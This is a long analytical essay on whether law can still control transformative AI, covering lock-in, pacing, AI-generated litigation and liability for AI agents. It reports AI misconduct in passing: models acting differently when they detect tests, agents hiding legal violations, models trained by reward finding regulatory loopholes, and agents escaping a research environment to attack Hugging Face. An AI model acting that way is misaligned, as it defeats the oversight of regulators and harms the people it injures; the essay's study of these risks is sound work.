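# Whether law can still control transformative AI, and how early rules become locked in

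## What legal control consists of, and what lock-in means

Legislatures are writing the first laws on artificial intelligence (AI) while the technology is still changing quickly. In the United States alone, lawmakers have introduced hundreds of AI bills over the last few years, according to *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026), and there is little agreement anywhere about which approach works best. Suppose a legislator asks an adviser whether to vote this year for a bill that would require developers of the most capable AI systems to test them before release and to pay for the harm they cause. The adviser worries that courts and regulators may be unable to enforce the bill once AI has changed society enough, which would make it useless just when it matters. The adviser also worries that the bill may work and last, and still be governing AI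 decades after anyone would choose to write it that way.

### Transformative AI

AI that changes society that much is usually called transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed, used the term from 2016 for AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser writes in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter this definition underestimate how large a change it describes. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The Industrial Revolution moved them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. Transformative AI would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution, and probably much faster.

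Others use "transformative" more loosely. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, separate three claims that the word tends to blur. AI might irreversibly change a single important domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It might spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Or it might remake society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Lawmakers should distinguish these claims because one branch of law could fail well before society as a whole has changed. For example, copyright or computer crime law might become unenforceable while the rest of society looks familiar.

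As of December 2026, AI is already ahead of people in some fields. On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of code, and two organizations that support computer-checked mathematics endorsed it the next day (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). By the middle of the year, cybersecurity worries following the release of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed signs of making governments less reluctant to set hard limits on AI, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026). AI has not yet caused a second Industrial Revolution. Most people still work, trade and use the courts much as they did ten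 years ago, so the adviser has to judge how a law would work in conditions nobody has seen.

### Six steps from rule to remedy

Legal control is a legal system's power to set rules, detect breaches, assign responsibility, decide disputes, impose remedies and amend the rules. An ordinary accident shows how these steps depend on each other. A man buys an electric kettle, the lid latch gives way, and boiling water scalds his hand.

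The *rule*, which existed before the man bought the kettle, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products. He will notice the scald but may blame his own clumsiness, so *detection* may depend on a hospital or a safety regulator noticing that forty other people have burned themselves on the same model. *Attribution* means tracing the injury to a weak spring in the latch, and the spring to an identifiable company. A court makes the *decision* after hearing both sides, or the parties settle because they can guess what it would decide. The *remedy* is money for the man and perhaps a recall of the kettles still in use. If weak latches turn out to be common, *amendment* follows, and the regulator tightens the safety requirements for every kettle sold afterwards.

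Legal control can fail if any one step fails. Even under the best-drafted liability statute, the man gets nothing if he cannot find out who made the kettle or if the maker has no assets. Each step also depends on a condition that lawyers rarely need to mention, such as harm that people can see or events that move slowly enough for a court to follow.

Scholars disagree about how far AI disturbs these conditions. Chesterman thinks much of the problem can be handled by ensuring that existing product liability and human rights law applies, provided that minimal transparency rules keep the actions of AI systems traceable to a person, a company or a state. This view depends heavily on traceability. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) describes automated decisions in medicine and criminal justice for which neither the human operator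 nor the algorithm bears full responsibility. In the terms of the kettle case, attribution has failed, and the injured person has nobody to sue.

Lawmakers can write a legal requirement as a rule or a standard. A rule fixes in advance what is allowed, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour. A standard, such as "reasonable care", leaves a judge to decide afterwards whether a driver went too fast in fog. An AI law could set a rule requiring a safety report for every model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, or a standard requiring developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic misuse.

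Rules are easy to apply and make clear what the law requires, but they become outdated. Chesterman points out that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that traffic law in many states makes it a crime to leave a car unattended. Legislators must amend both before crewless ships and driverless cars can operate. Broad wording can instead come to cover too much, as with his example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, threatened people with jail for sharing a password with a spouse. Rules therefore depend on legislators to amend them, while standards depend on judges who can keep up with the cases. The adviser's choice between them should depend partly on whether legislators or judges are more likely to do so.

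Remedies also differ in when they apply. Damages, fines and prison come after the harm, while licences, compulsory tests and court orders to stop can come before it. The drug thalidomide shows why a legal system may move towards prevention. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities, an injury that money could not repair. The United States then passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which, as Eguiluz and colleagues recount, required rigorous clinical trials for new drugs. But testing beforehand requires somebody to know what to test for, and regulators learned that from thalidomide only after it had harmed people.

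### Path dependence and lock-in

Once a law is in force, people arrange their affairs around it, which makes it harder to undo. Economists who study the same process in technology call it path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier choices that could easily have gone another way. Puffert's *Path Dependence* uses the standard example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. The engineer George Stephenson had worked on a mining tramway with a gauge of 4 feet 8.5 inches, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. More than half of the world's railways use that gauge today, though many engineers consider it too narrow. If a rival team with a wider gauge had won the contract, railway gauges around the world would be different today.

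Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imagined observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours, so a lock-in can happen without anyone alive noticing it. The definition applies to both good and bad outcomes, so human extinction and the permanent survival of democracy would both count.

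The three writers argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed goals for millions of years. They note that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. That description also fits an ordinary statute, which may survive changes of government and of technology but which a majority can repeal at any time.

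*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, gives the classic explanation of why early accidents matter so much. In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Both technologies show increasing returns, meaning each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In Puffert's numerical version, a buyer's payoff starts at 10 for the preferred technology and 8 for the other, and each payoff rises by 1 for every ten earlier adoptions of that technology.

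| Adoptions so far | Buyer who prefers A gets | Buyer who prefers B gets | What the next buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 0, B 0 | 10 from A, 8 from B | 8 from A, 10 from B | Follows own taste |
| A 30, B 20 | 13 from A, 10 from B | 11 from A, 12 from B | Follows own taste |
| A 50, B 20 | 15 from A, 10 from B | 13 from A, 12 from B | Chooses A |

A buyer who prefers B compares 8 + *a*/10 with 10 + *b*/10, where *a* and *b* are the numbers of earlier adoptions of A and B, and switches to A once *a* − *b* exceeds 20. A buyer who prefers A switches to B once B leads by the same margin. Until one of these limits is crossed, the lead changes at random, as if a coin toss decided each adoption. One technology is certain to cross its limit eventually, after about 440 adoptions on average, and from then on everyone buys it. An observer who knows every payoff can predict that one technology will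 take the whole market, but has only an even chance of predicting which.

By the same arithmetic, the longer a subsidy to B is delayed while A's lead grows, the larger it must be to win back the buyers who prefer B. Slightly more than 0.1 per buyer is enough when A leads by 21, but the subsidy must exceed 10 when A leads by 120. That is the full value B had at the start for the buyers who liked it most.

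The winner may also be the worse technology. In a variant with identical buyers, A is worth 10 to the first buyer and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at only 4 but gains 3. Every newcomer sensibly chooses A. After ninety adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if buyers had chosen it instead.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of this theory, replied that people are not so short-sighted. A firm that owned B and foresaw those payoffs could sell it below cost to the first buyers and recover the money later. Puffert accepts the logic but answers that path dependence matters most where nobody can foresee the payoffs, as is normal with a new technology. In the published version of the model, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur found that foresight, in the form of rational expectations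 about what others will choose, can even strengthen the tendency to lock in.

The most famous supposed case is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traced the layout to an early typewriter whose metal typebars jammed. Later machines avoided this fault, but by then teachers had built touch typing around QWERTY. Typists learned QWERTY because offices used it, and offices kept buying it because typists knew it. Retraining people also cost more than altering machines. David argued that the industry had settled on the wrong system, citing US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days.

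That last part has not held up well. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious and pointed to studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 per cent at most, although the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman puts it nearer 10. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) disputes the idea that QWERTY was an accident. In a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain, letters whose typebars sat side by side on the early machine follow one another only 146 times, compared with 2,358 times if the machine had used the Dvorak layout. QWERTY was thus an excellent solution to jamming. Jamming ended long ago and the layout is still here, as path dependence would predict, although Galbraith and Kay suggest other reasons for its survival. QWERTY is decent evidence that early choices can persist, but because Dvorak's advantage appears modest, it is poor evidence that this does much harm.

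Another difficulty in applying this to law is that a legislature can order everyone to switch at once, as Sweden did when it moved traffic from the left to the right in 1967, whereas scattered typists cannot coordinate such a change. If laws lock in, they must do so partly by another route. Britain's coal wagons suggest one, in which the law gives owners rights they stand to lose, and those rights outlast the reason for granting them. In the mid-nineteenth century, regulators gave the collieries that owned wagons certain rights to protect them from unfair dealing by the railways. By the early twentieth century, Puffert relates, those rights obliged the railways to carry even small, outdated wagons at set rates or pay heavy compensation. The historian Scott estimated that modern wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56 per cent. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended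 the small wagons as convenient for customers, but Scott found few customers who benefited. The small wagons stayed in use until the state nationalised both industries after the Second World War.

### Too early and too late

Arthur's subsidy is cheap early on, when nobody knows which technology deserves it, and ruinously expensive later. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge had described the same problem for the control of technology in general, now called the Collingridge dilemma: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people can see the need, change has become expensive and slow. Eguiluz and colleagues note that Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable and argued for controls that adapt to new evidence, although it is often cited as a reason to give up on control.

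The pacing problem is the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. People often confuse it with a separate problem, that a technology is easy to steer only for a limited time. Even a legislature that understood AI perfectly would face the pacing problem, since drafting, debate and litigation take years. Transformative AI would probably make both problems worse by shortening the time in which steering is easy and by leaving the law further behind with each year of delay.

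Carvão and colleagues report that advocates of a light touch credit the modern internet economy to the 1990s decision to shield it from regulation, while advocates of precaution blame that decision for social media's effects on mental health and democracy. Both may be right, since one policy can produce both an industry and its harms. They also warn that detailed mandates for a new technology risk fixing early assumptions in law. For the adviser, this risk is the strongest reason to hesitate, and it applies more to a bill's particular clauses than to having a bill at all.

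### Lasting on paper, working in practice

A law's durability is separate from its effectiveness, so a law can stay in force while achieving nothing. Suppose a statute requires a named bank officer to sign off on every loan refusal an AI system makes. The officer can read the files when there are fifty refusals a day, but at fifty thousand an hour the software simply adds the officer's name to each one. The statute then protects no one, even though nobody has repealed it or openly broken it. Eguiluz and colleagues suggest that human overseers without the training or authority to intervene may be worse than none, because they give the decisions a false legitimacy.

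A rule's effects can also outlast the rule. A costly testing requirement might be repealed after only four years, but if small developers have sold out to large ones by then, repeal will not bring them back. The coal-wagon rights, by contrast, caused trouble because they lasted and worked as written.

So the adviser needs separate estimates of whether the six steps would still function under transformative AI and of how long the bill, or its effects, would persist. Persistence is not reassuring if the steps are unlikely to function. A law that stays in force after it stops working can do harm by blocking a better one, because its defenders can always say that the matter is already regulated.

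## Finding the step at which enforcement would fail

Detection, decision and amendment depend on how quickly and how well people can read, argue and write. AI already does much of this work faster and more cheaply than lawyers do, so it would disrupt these three steps before the others. Attribution and damages raise the separate question of who pays. Although courts are already showing strain, a law on advanced AI is more likely to fail at amendment, because the companies it binds may find a gap in the rules long before the legislature can close it.

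### AI agents as subjects, users and makers of law

AI agents are AI systems that pursue goals with little human supervision. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects them to become subjects of law, users of law, and makers and enforcers of law. In Kolt's example, a start-up founder leaves the early work to agents. One agent scrapes websites for market data, perhaps against their terms of service. Another writes revenue forecasts that may amount to fraud. The law does not treat these agents as persons, but their actions either comply with it or break it, so in practice they are subjects of law. They become users of law when they buy data under a contract or demand a refund from a seller who fails to deliver. An agent cannot yet sue in its own name, though Kolt notes that some websites already hire out humans to act for agents.

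AI agents that are subject to the law give regulators far more conduct to watch, and agents that use the law give courts more contracts and disputes to handle. Agents that help make the law would affect legislatures and courts at once. In 2023 a Brazilian city government used AI to draft legislation, and some US federal judges have used it to research and draft opinions. Most agents are likely to run on a handful of models, so the same model might draft a statute and then advise the judge who interprets it. Its biases would then affect both the statute and the ruling, making the judge a weaker check on the drafting. Agents might also write the rules that bind them. Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude models lists several Claude models among its authors, although the company invited them to take part.

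Amendment could also fail by becoming too fast. If agents rewrote rules every day, nobody could be sure what the law required on a given day. Kolt adds that people might be unable to follow the reasoning in judgments that agents wrote, or to meet the standards of care that agents set. A legislature can keep the final vote, but its members would still have to understand what they were voting on.

### Breaches that look like compliance

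Detection would fail if AI systems, or the people running them, could break the law in ways investigators did not recognise. Kolt warns that very capable agents might avoid open violations and commit hidden ones. Today's models can often distinguish tests from real use and behave differently as a result, which makes tests of whether they obey the law less informative.

This failure would be hard to see, because recorded violations would fall whether there were fewer breaches or the regulator missed more of them. One way to tell the difference is to plant violations and count how many the regulator catches, as airport inspectors do when they try to carry dummy weapons through security.

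AI helps the regulator too. Agents could search tax records for evasion, or watch every traffic camera in a city. Kolt worries that this may work too well. If every minor offence led to a penalty, people who wanted to contest an unjust law might be punished before a court had heard them, and civil disobedience would become nearly impossible. Very good detection would then make laws harder to amend. For a bill that requires developers to test their models, missed breaches are the greater danger, because most of the evidence is on the developers' own computers.

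### How well AI finds loopholes

A company does not need to hide a breach if it can get the same result lawfully. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in 2022, partly by limiting how fast the chips could exchange data, Nvidia designed new versions that fell below the limit. The government tightened the rule in 2023, Nvidia produced another chip, and in 2025 the government required a license to export it. Large companies have always been able to pay people to find lawful ways around rules, and AI could make that help available to everyone.

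In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily AI models find such gaps. They built SOCIOHack, a set of 72 simulated settings in areas such as finance, healthcare and immigration. Thirty-two reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 retell the same 20 in invented worlds, so that a model cannot rely on knowledge of real institutions.

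In each setting, a model receives the rules and the scoring criteria, then writes a plan. A second model predicts what the plan would achieve and scores it. Reinforcement learning then makes the first model more likely to write high-scoring kinds of plan in the next round. Nobody tells the first model to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploits one, the system adds a rule against it, which applies from the next round on.

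In the historical settings, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 per cent of the loopholes that the authorities had later closed, and 90.85 per cent of the strategies it produced matched a known loophole. Four other models, trained the same way, rediscovered between 46 and 52 per cent. All five were openly available, and the main one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, was small by the standards of late 2026. In a setting based on US drug patents, the main model pointed to reforms in the order in which they happened, in 2003 and 2013, and then to others that Congress was still considering.

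When Liu and colleagues extended five settings from 10 rounds to 100, the model kept finding new loopholes after earlier ones were closed, although scores peaked early. Later plans often reused the old mechanism, reworded to fit the new clause. Heavier penalties delayed the first discovery but did not much reduce the total number of loopholes found. When asked to review its own strategies, the model flagged only 37 per cent of them as exploitative.

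The training matters less than these figures suggest. The same model without that training, asked for an equal number of plans in one go, rediscovered 53.75 per cent of the historical loopholes. In the invented worlds it beat the trained version by 60.6 to 52.1 per cent. This is not reassuring, because anyone willing to ask an ordinary model for many plans can do most of what the trained one did. Memory may explain part of the historical result, since the models' pretraining data could have included news about the real loopholes, but it cannot easily explain how they found the planted ones.

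The result on patching is narrow because a plan counted as valid if it kept to the wording of the added clauses, which an AI had written. No judge could reject a plan for defeating a rule's purpose, as courts in many countries can under general anti-avoidance rules in tax law. Liu and colleagues also did not test human review or monitoring after a rule takes effect. Their experiment is good evidence that a legislature which adds one prohibition at a time will fail to stop a persistent search for loopholes, but much weaker evidence that broader legal standards would fail.

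### Whether the two sides' advantages cancel out

Liu and colleagues suggest that a ministry use the same kind of model to search a bill for loopholes before parliament votes on it, with human experts checking what the model proposes. Suppose a bill has twenty loopholes and the ministry's model finds twelve. A company using the same model will mostly find the twelve that the ministry has already closed, but a company with a better model will find some of the other eight, and it may need only one. The ministry therefore has the advantage when both sides have equally good models, because it moves first, but even a slightly better model can give the company the advantage. Under the bill on the adviser's desk, the regulated companies build the models, so each will have its newest model before the ministry does unless the law gives the ministry early access.

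Regulators have other strengths. They can set the rules for disputes, for instance by making a company prove its conduct was safe or by sending the case to a specialist tribunal. They can require a licence for an activity, which leaves much less room for creative compliance than a list of prohibitions. They can prepare a rule in private for months, and a rich state can buy more computing power and expertise than almost any company it regulates. AI might also make standards such as "reasonable care" easier to follow, by predicting how a judge would apply them to a particular plan.

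Regulated companies have an advantage because they can adopt a new tool the day it appears, without a procurement process or a public consultation. They can study the whole text of the law while keeping their own conduct private. They can carry on while a dispute is pending, and use the profits from one successful loophole to pay the lawyers and lobbyists who defend it. AI could also weaken standards, which work best when unusual cases are rare, by giving thousands of companies plausible arguments that each deserve a hearing. Much ordinary law has remained effective mainly because finding and exploiting its weaknesses was too expensive.

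Companies get their advantages without doing anything special, while governments have to claim theirs in advance, so the regulated side should win if legal institutions stay roughly as they are. Optimism about law is still reasonable for a small number of high-stakes rules, where a government might pay for licensing, close monitoring, a tribunal and access to the best models. No government could do this for every provision on tax, housing and consumer credit. The adviser's bill is one of the few that a state could defend this way, but only if the bill creates the powers to do so, including a quick way to redraft rules.

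Timing would show whether enforcement is failing at the amendment step. Regulators can record how long they take to close a loophole and how long companies then take to find the next one. If companies are consistently faster, the rule has an open loophole most of the time, even if lawmakers keep amending it. The chip controls come close to this pattern. The government took about a year to respond to Nvidia's first redesign and more than a year to respond to the second.

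### More cases than judges can hear

Enforcement fails at the decision step when disputes reach the courts faster than judges can resolve them. The best evidence comes from Shah and Levy (2026). *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* covers more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding cases brought by prisoners. For almost two decades, about 11 per cent of these cases involved someone without a lawyer, but by the 2025 fiscal year the share had reached 16.8 per cent. The number of such cases rose from an average of about 23,000 a year to 41,490, and eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 in 2026 by May.

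To check whether AI was involved, Shah and Levy ran a detector over 1,600 complaints. It found AI-generated text in 1 per cent of those from 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. State courts may be seeing more of this. According to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*, Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in over a third of this year's civil suits, excluding debt collection, in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. Shah and Levy do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise in federal cases, since everyone gained access to the same tools at once, leaving no comparison group. But the timing and pattern of the rise are consistent with that explanation. Filings rose in nearly every state and mainly in simple kinds of case, while patent and securities suits hardly changed.

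US courts are coping so far, in that federal cases without lawyers take about as long to resolve as they did before the pandemic. But each case now involves more work. By mid-2025, the filings, orders and other docket entries these cases generated in their first six months had risen 158 per cent above the earlier average. Only Congress can create more federal judgeships. In Canada, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal has warned litigants and said that AI has created problems of access to justice, according to Mach (2026), *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* reports that some British public bodies are also struggling with AI-written complaints.

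The recent surge in cases filed without lawyers is partly good news for people who could never afford one, but *The New Pro Se* (2026), which examined about 2.8 million federal filings, found no improvement in win rates so far. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 per cent of their federal cases between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*.

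Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, explain why better tools may not help. Each side in a lawsuit has to outdo the other, so when both can produce more, both have to do so to keep up. Their example is the exchange of documents before trial. Computers should have made this cheaper, but lawyers requested and handed over more documents, and costs stayed high. Human judges then have to read what both sides write. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply the volume of litigation by two to five. Arbel also calculated that moving all US funding for civil legal aid to the federal courts would expand their capacity by 30 per cent at most.

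American debt collection shows how enforcement can fail. Lawsuits rose from 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, after technology made it easy to buy old debts and sue over them. Some courts passed the cases to assistants or ran "judgeless courtrooms" with loose standards of evidence. More than 70 per cent of defendants lose because they never respond. The courts still issue many decisions in these cases, but often nobody has weighed the claim.

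Curl and colleagues would let willing parties take their disputes to AI arbitrators, but they oppose replacing judges, partly because the US Constitution probably requires human ones. A suit over whether an AI developer took reasonable care would be complex. The suits now multiplying are simpler, but they would still delay it because all of them wait in the same queue.

### Could cheaper lawsuits speed up the law?

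Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, is more hopeful about the same fall in costs. Judges develop the common law case by case, so more trials give them more chances to revise it. Courts took decades to adapt liability law to the railways, but Thompson thinks they might adapt it to self-driving cars in ten years or less.

The argument depends on why people settle. Suppose the buyer of a used van sues the seller for $10,000. The buyer puts the chance of winning at 60 per cent, the seller puts it at 40 per cent, and a trial would cost each of them $2,000. The buyer will accept anything above $4,000 ($6,000 in expected winnings minus the $2,000 cost), and the seller will pay up to $6,000 ($4,000 in expected losses plus the $2,000 cost), so they can settle anywhere in between. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $500 each, the buyer wants at least $5,500 and the seller will pay no more than $4,500, so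 they go to court.

AI also makes it cheaper to write thorough contracts, which prevent disputes. Thompson expects the clearest acceleration in tort law, which deals with harms such as accidents, because the parties usually have no contract. In contract and property law, the two effects work in opposite directions.

The van case goes to trial only because the parties disagree about the odds. If both put the buyer's chance at 50 per cent, they can settle for any amount between $4,500 and $5,500. An AI that gave both sides the same reliable forecast would keep many disputes out of court, so the law would develop more slowly. Courts also can't set precedent faster unless judges have time to write it, and judges are already in short supply. Thompson concedes that overloaded courts may raise fees or tighten the rules on who can sue, which would screen out some of the cases that might have changed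 the law.

Hyperlaw is most plausible for well-argued cases in courts with the capacity to hear them. Even there, it would help standards far more than rules, which only a legislature can amend. Faster change may also lead companies to hold back useful investments if they cannot tell what next year's liability rules will be.

### Moving out of reach

All three steps assume that the conduct happens within the legal system's territory. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) cites Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who observes that large technology companies cross borders easily while enforcement falls to many small, under-funded agencies. Under the chip controls, Chinese companies that could not buy restricted chips rented access to them in Indonesia. When the United States extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by a restricted one, some owners cut their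 stakes to 49.9 per cent.

An AI company would find it hard to escape a law by moving abroad. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres, which companies cannot simply move in response to a vote. A law can also apply to whatever a company sells in a country, wherever it was made. A kettle manufacturer cannot avoid British safety rules by building its factory abroad, and an AI company that wants British customers is in much the same position.

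This hold is weakest where there is no sale to regulate. Anyone can copy a model whose developer has published it for download, and an attacker abroad can launch a cyberattack without having customers in the country. The first visible sign of escape would be developers keeping their customers in a country but moving their training and testing beyond the reach of its inspectors. The adviser's bill should therefore impose duties on supplying a model as well as on building one. Enforcing it against developers who don't seek access to the market would still require help from other governments.

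### Is law becoming redundant?

Veitch takes the most sceptical position, arguing that AI is "making law selectively redundant". Courts would go on handling divorces and burglaries while the most powerful AI systems escaped their control. Veitch calls this a-legality, meaning that conduct is neither legal nor illegal because the law's categories do not apply to it. An AI agent is not a legal person, does not fear prison, and can copy itself or move within seconds. Some agents already run on blockchains, shared digital ledgers that no single party controls, and can manage their own money and computing power. Veitch thinks authoritarian states will do no better than democracies, because even the harshest policing cannot deter software.

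Part of this case needs no assumptions about autonomous machines. Law often protects the powerful instead of restraining them. Until the 1990s, English law gave a wife no remedy if her husband raped her, though most lawyers would have called England a model of the rule of law. The European Union's AI Act excludes military and national security uses. Governments also buy surveillance and security systems from the companies they are supposed to supervise, which gives them a reason to keep the details secret. These are good reasons to doubt that legislators will choose to control AI, but they do not show that law would fail if legislators did.

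The weakest premise in Veitch's argument is that law cannot control something it cannot punish or treat as a person. Veitch compares applying modern law to autonomous AI with reading a criminal statute to a horse. But legal systems have governed horses for centuries by making their owners fence them in and pay for the damage when they escape. Similarly, a court can order a company to switch off a program even if the program cannot understand the order.

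Kolt's position is easier to defend. Agents can break the law in practice whether or not they are persons, but people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. The law can then control an agent only if a court can reach someone who is still able to stop it. There may be no such person if the agent rents its own computers through anonymous accounts, and Veitch's conclusion would follow. The law could still control a model running in its developer's own data centre, as long as the developer can turn it off.

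## Checking whether damages and court orders can still correct harm

Even when a developer can switch its model off, the people the model has already harmed will want compensation. To win damages they need an identifiable wrongdoer, proof that the wrongdoer caused the harm, a harm that money can repair, and a defendant able to pay. Transformative AI would make all of these conditions harder to meet, and some of the difficulty is already visible.

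In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. They should have been confined to OpenAI's research environment, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it.

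### Which agent did it?

OpenAI was running all of those agents, so it hardly matters which one took which step. The question becomes hard when different people build, alter and run an agent. Suppose a furniture shop rents a sales agent from a reseller, which made it by altering a free model. The shop runs 400 copies, each with its own instructions and memory. One copy invents a warranty to close a sale, and the shop deletes that copy the same evening.

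The agent is not a legal person, so the customer cannot sue it. Kolt adds that it is difficult to hold the human behind an autonomous agent vicariously liable. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong, which assumes the employee was legally capable of committing one.

Kolt also cites *How to Count AIs* (2026), by Yonathan Arbel and colleagues, on liability and "individuation", the problem of deciding what counts as one agent. In the furniture shop, the agent could be the downloaded model, the single running copy, or the copy together with its instructions and memory. An order to shut down the model would also affect thousands of unrelated businesses. An order against the single copy would come too late, because that copy no longer exists, and it would not affect the other 399 copies, which may have the same fault. The reseller's changes to the model also make it harder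 to settle who is responsible. The reseller can blame the original training, the model's developer can blame the changes, and the shop can blame both the reseller and the developer.

A court can avoid counting agents by holding whoever runs them liable for all of them. A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). However, Anthropic warned the same month that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Even if courts accept the group's argument, it will not help a victim who cannot find out who was running the agent. This problem is the main reason for proposals to register agents.

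### Evidence in the defendant's hands

An engineer could take the kettle apart and find the weak spring. Investigating an AI agent requires its execution trace, the record of each step it took, which is usually held by the company that ran it. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for the full traces and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither by late July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). California alleges that OpenAI later answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A judge can order a company to hand over records only if the company kept them, so the adviser's bill should require developers to do so.

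Causation is harder to prove when several AI systems contribute to one harm. Suppose a man makes a pathogen with advice from three chatbots, and nobody can tell which answer made the difference. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in 1980, when people had been harmed before birth by the drug DES and nobody could tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to sue the manufacturers, each of which would pay according to its market share. But the pills were interchangeable, whereas AI models have different safeguards, so dividing damages by market share would make careful developers pay for the carelessness of others.

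### A company with too little to lose

Some harms are too large for any payment to put right. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. The threat of damages could still prevent a catastrophe if it made precautions worth buying. The threat works poorly when a company is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court might award.

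Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, the developer is worth $50 billion, and a $2 billion precaution would cut the probability of the disaster by one percentage point.

- Society's gain: 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion
- The developer's saving in expected damages: 0.01 × $50 billion = $0.5 billion

Society would gain five times what the precaution costs, but the developer would save only a quarter of that cost, so it declines. The precaution would pay for itself only if the developer had at least $200 billion to lose. This calculation assumes the best case for deterrence, in which victims always win. If they won only half the time, the developer's saving would fall to $0.25 billion. In an essay in Noema, Weil adds that once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster could get.

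Weil writes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current US law makes this worse because victims must prove negligence and can rarely win large punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Weil would apply strict liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies strict liability to keeping wild animals and blasting with dynamite.

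Under strict liability, victims don't have to show what a careful developer would have done. But it can deter a judgment-proof company less than negligence does. If the precaution cuts the risk from 5 per cent to 4 per cent, the developer still saves only $0.5 billion in expected damages under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so it avoids expected damages of $2.5 billion (5 per cent of $50 billion) and has reason to spend the $2 billion. Negligence gives it that reason only if a court would recognise that reasonable care required the precaution, which is doubtful when hardly anyone outside the company understands it.

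### Making near misses expensive

Weil's main proposal is that courts use punitive damages to make companies pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. Courts would add these damages when an AI system causes a harm that the company can pay for and the same conduct could have led to a catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack might qualify if a court found that it came close enough to causing much greater harm.

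Suppose the $2 billion precaution also cuts the chance of such a near miss by ten percentage points, and a near miss costs the developer $20 billion in punitive damages. The precaution now saves another $2 billion (0.10 × $20 billion), or $2.5 billion in all, so the developer takes it.

Making the developer bear the whole risk would take far larger awards. Its original saving is $9.5 billion less than society's gain, and making up that difference through near misses would require an award of $95 billion each time ($9.5 billion ÷ 0.10). The developer could not pay that either. Its $50 billion would cover the award only if the precaution cut the chance of a near miss by at least 19 percentage points. Awards that a developer can afford can therefore change its decision, but they can make it bear the full risk only where near misses are common.

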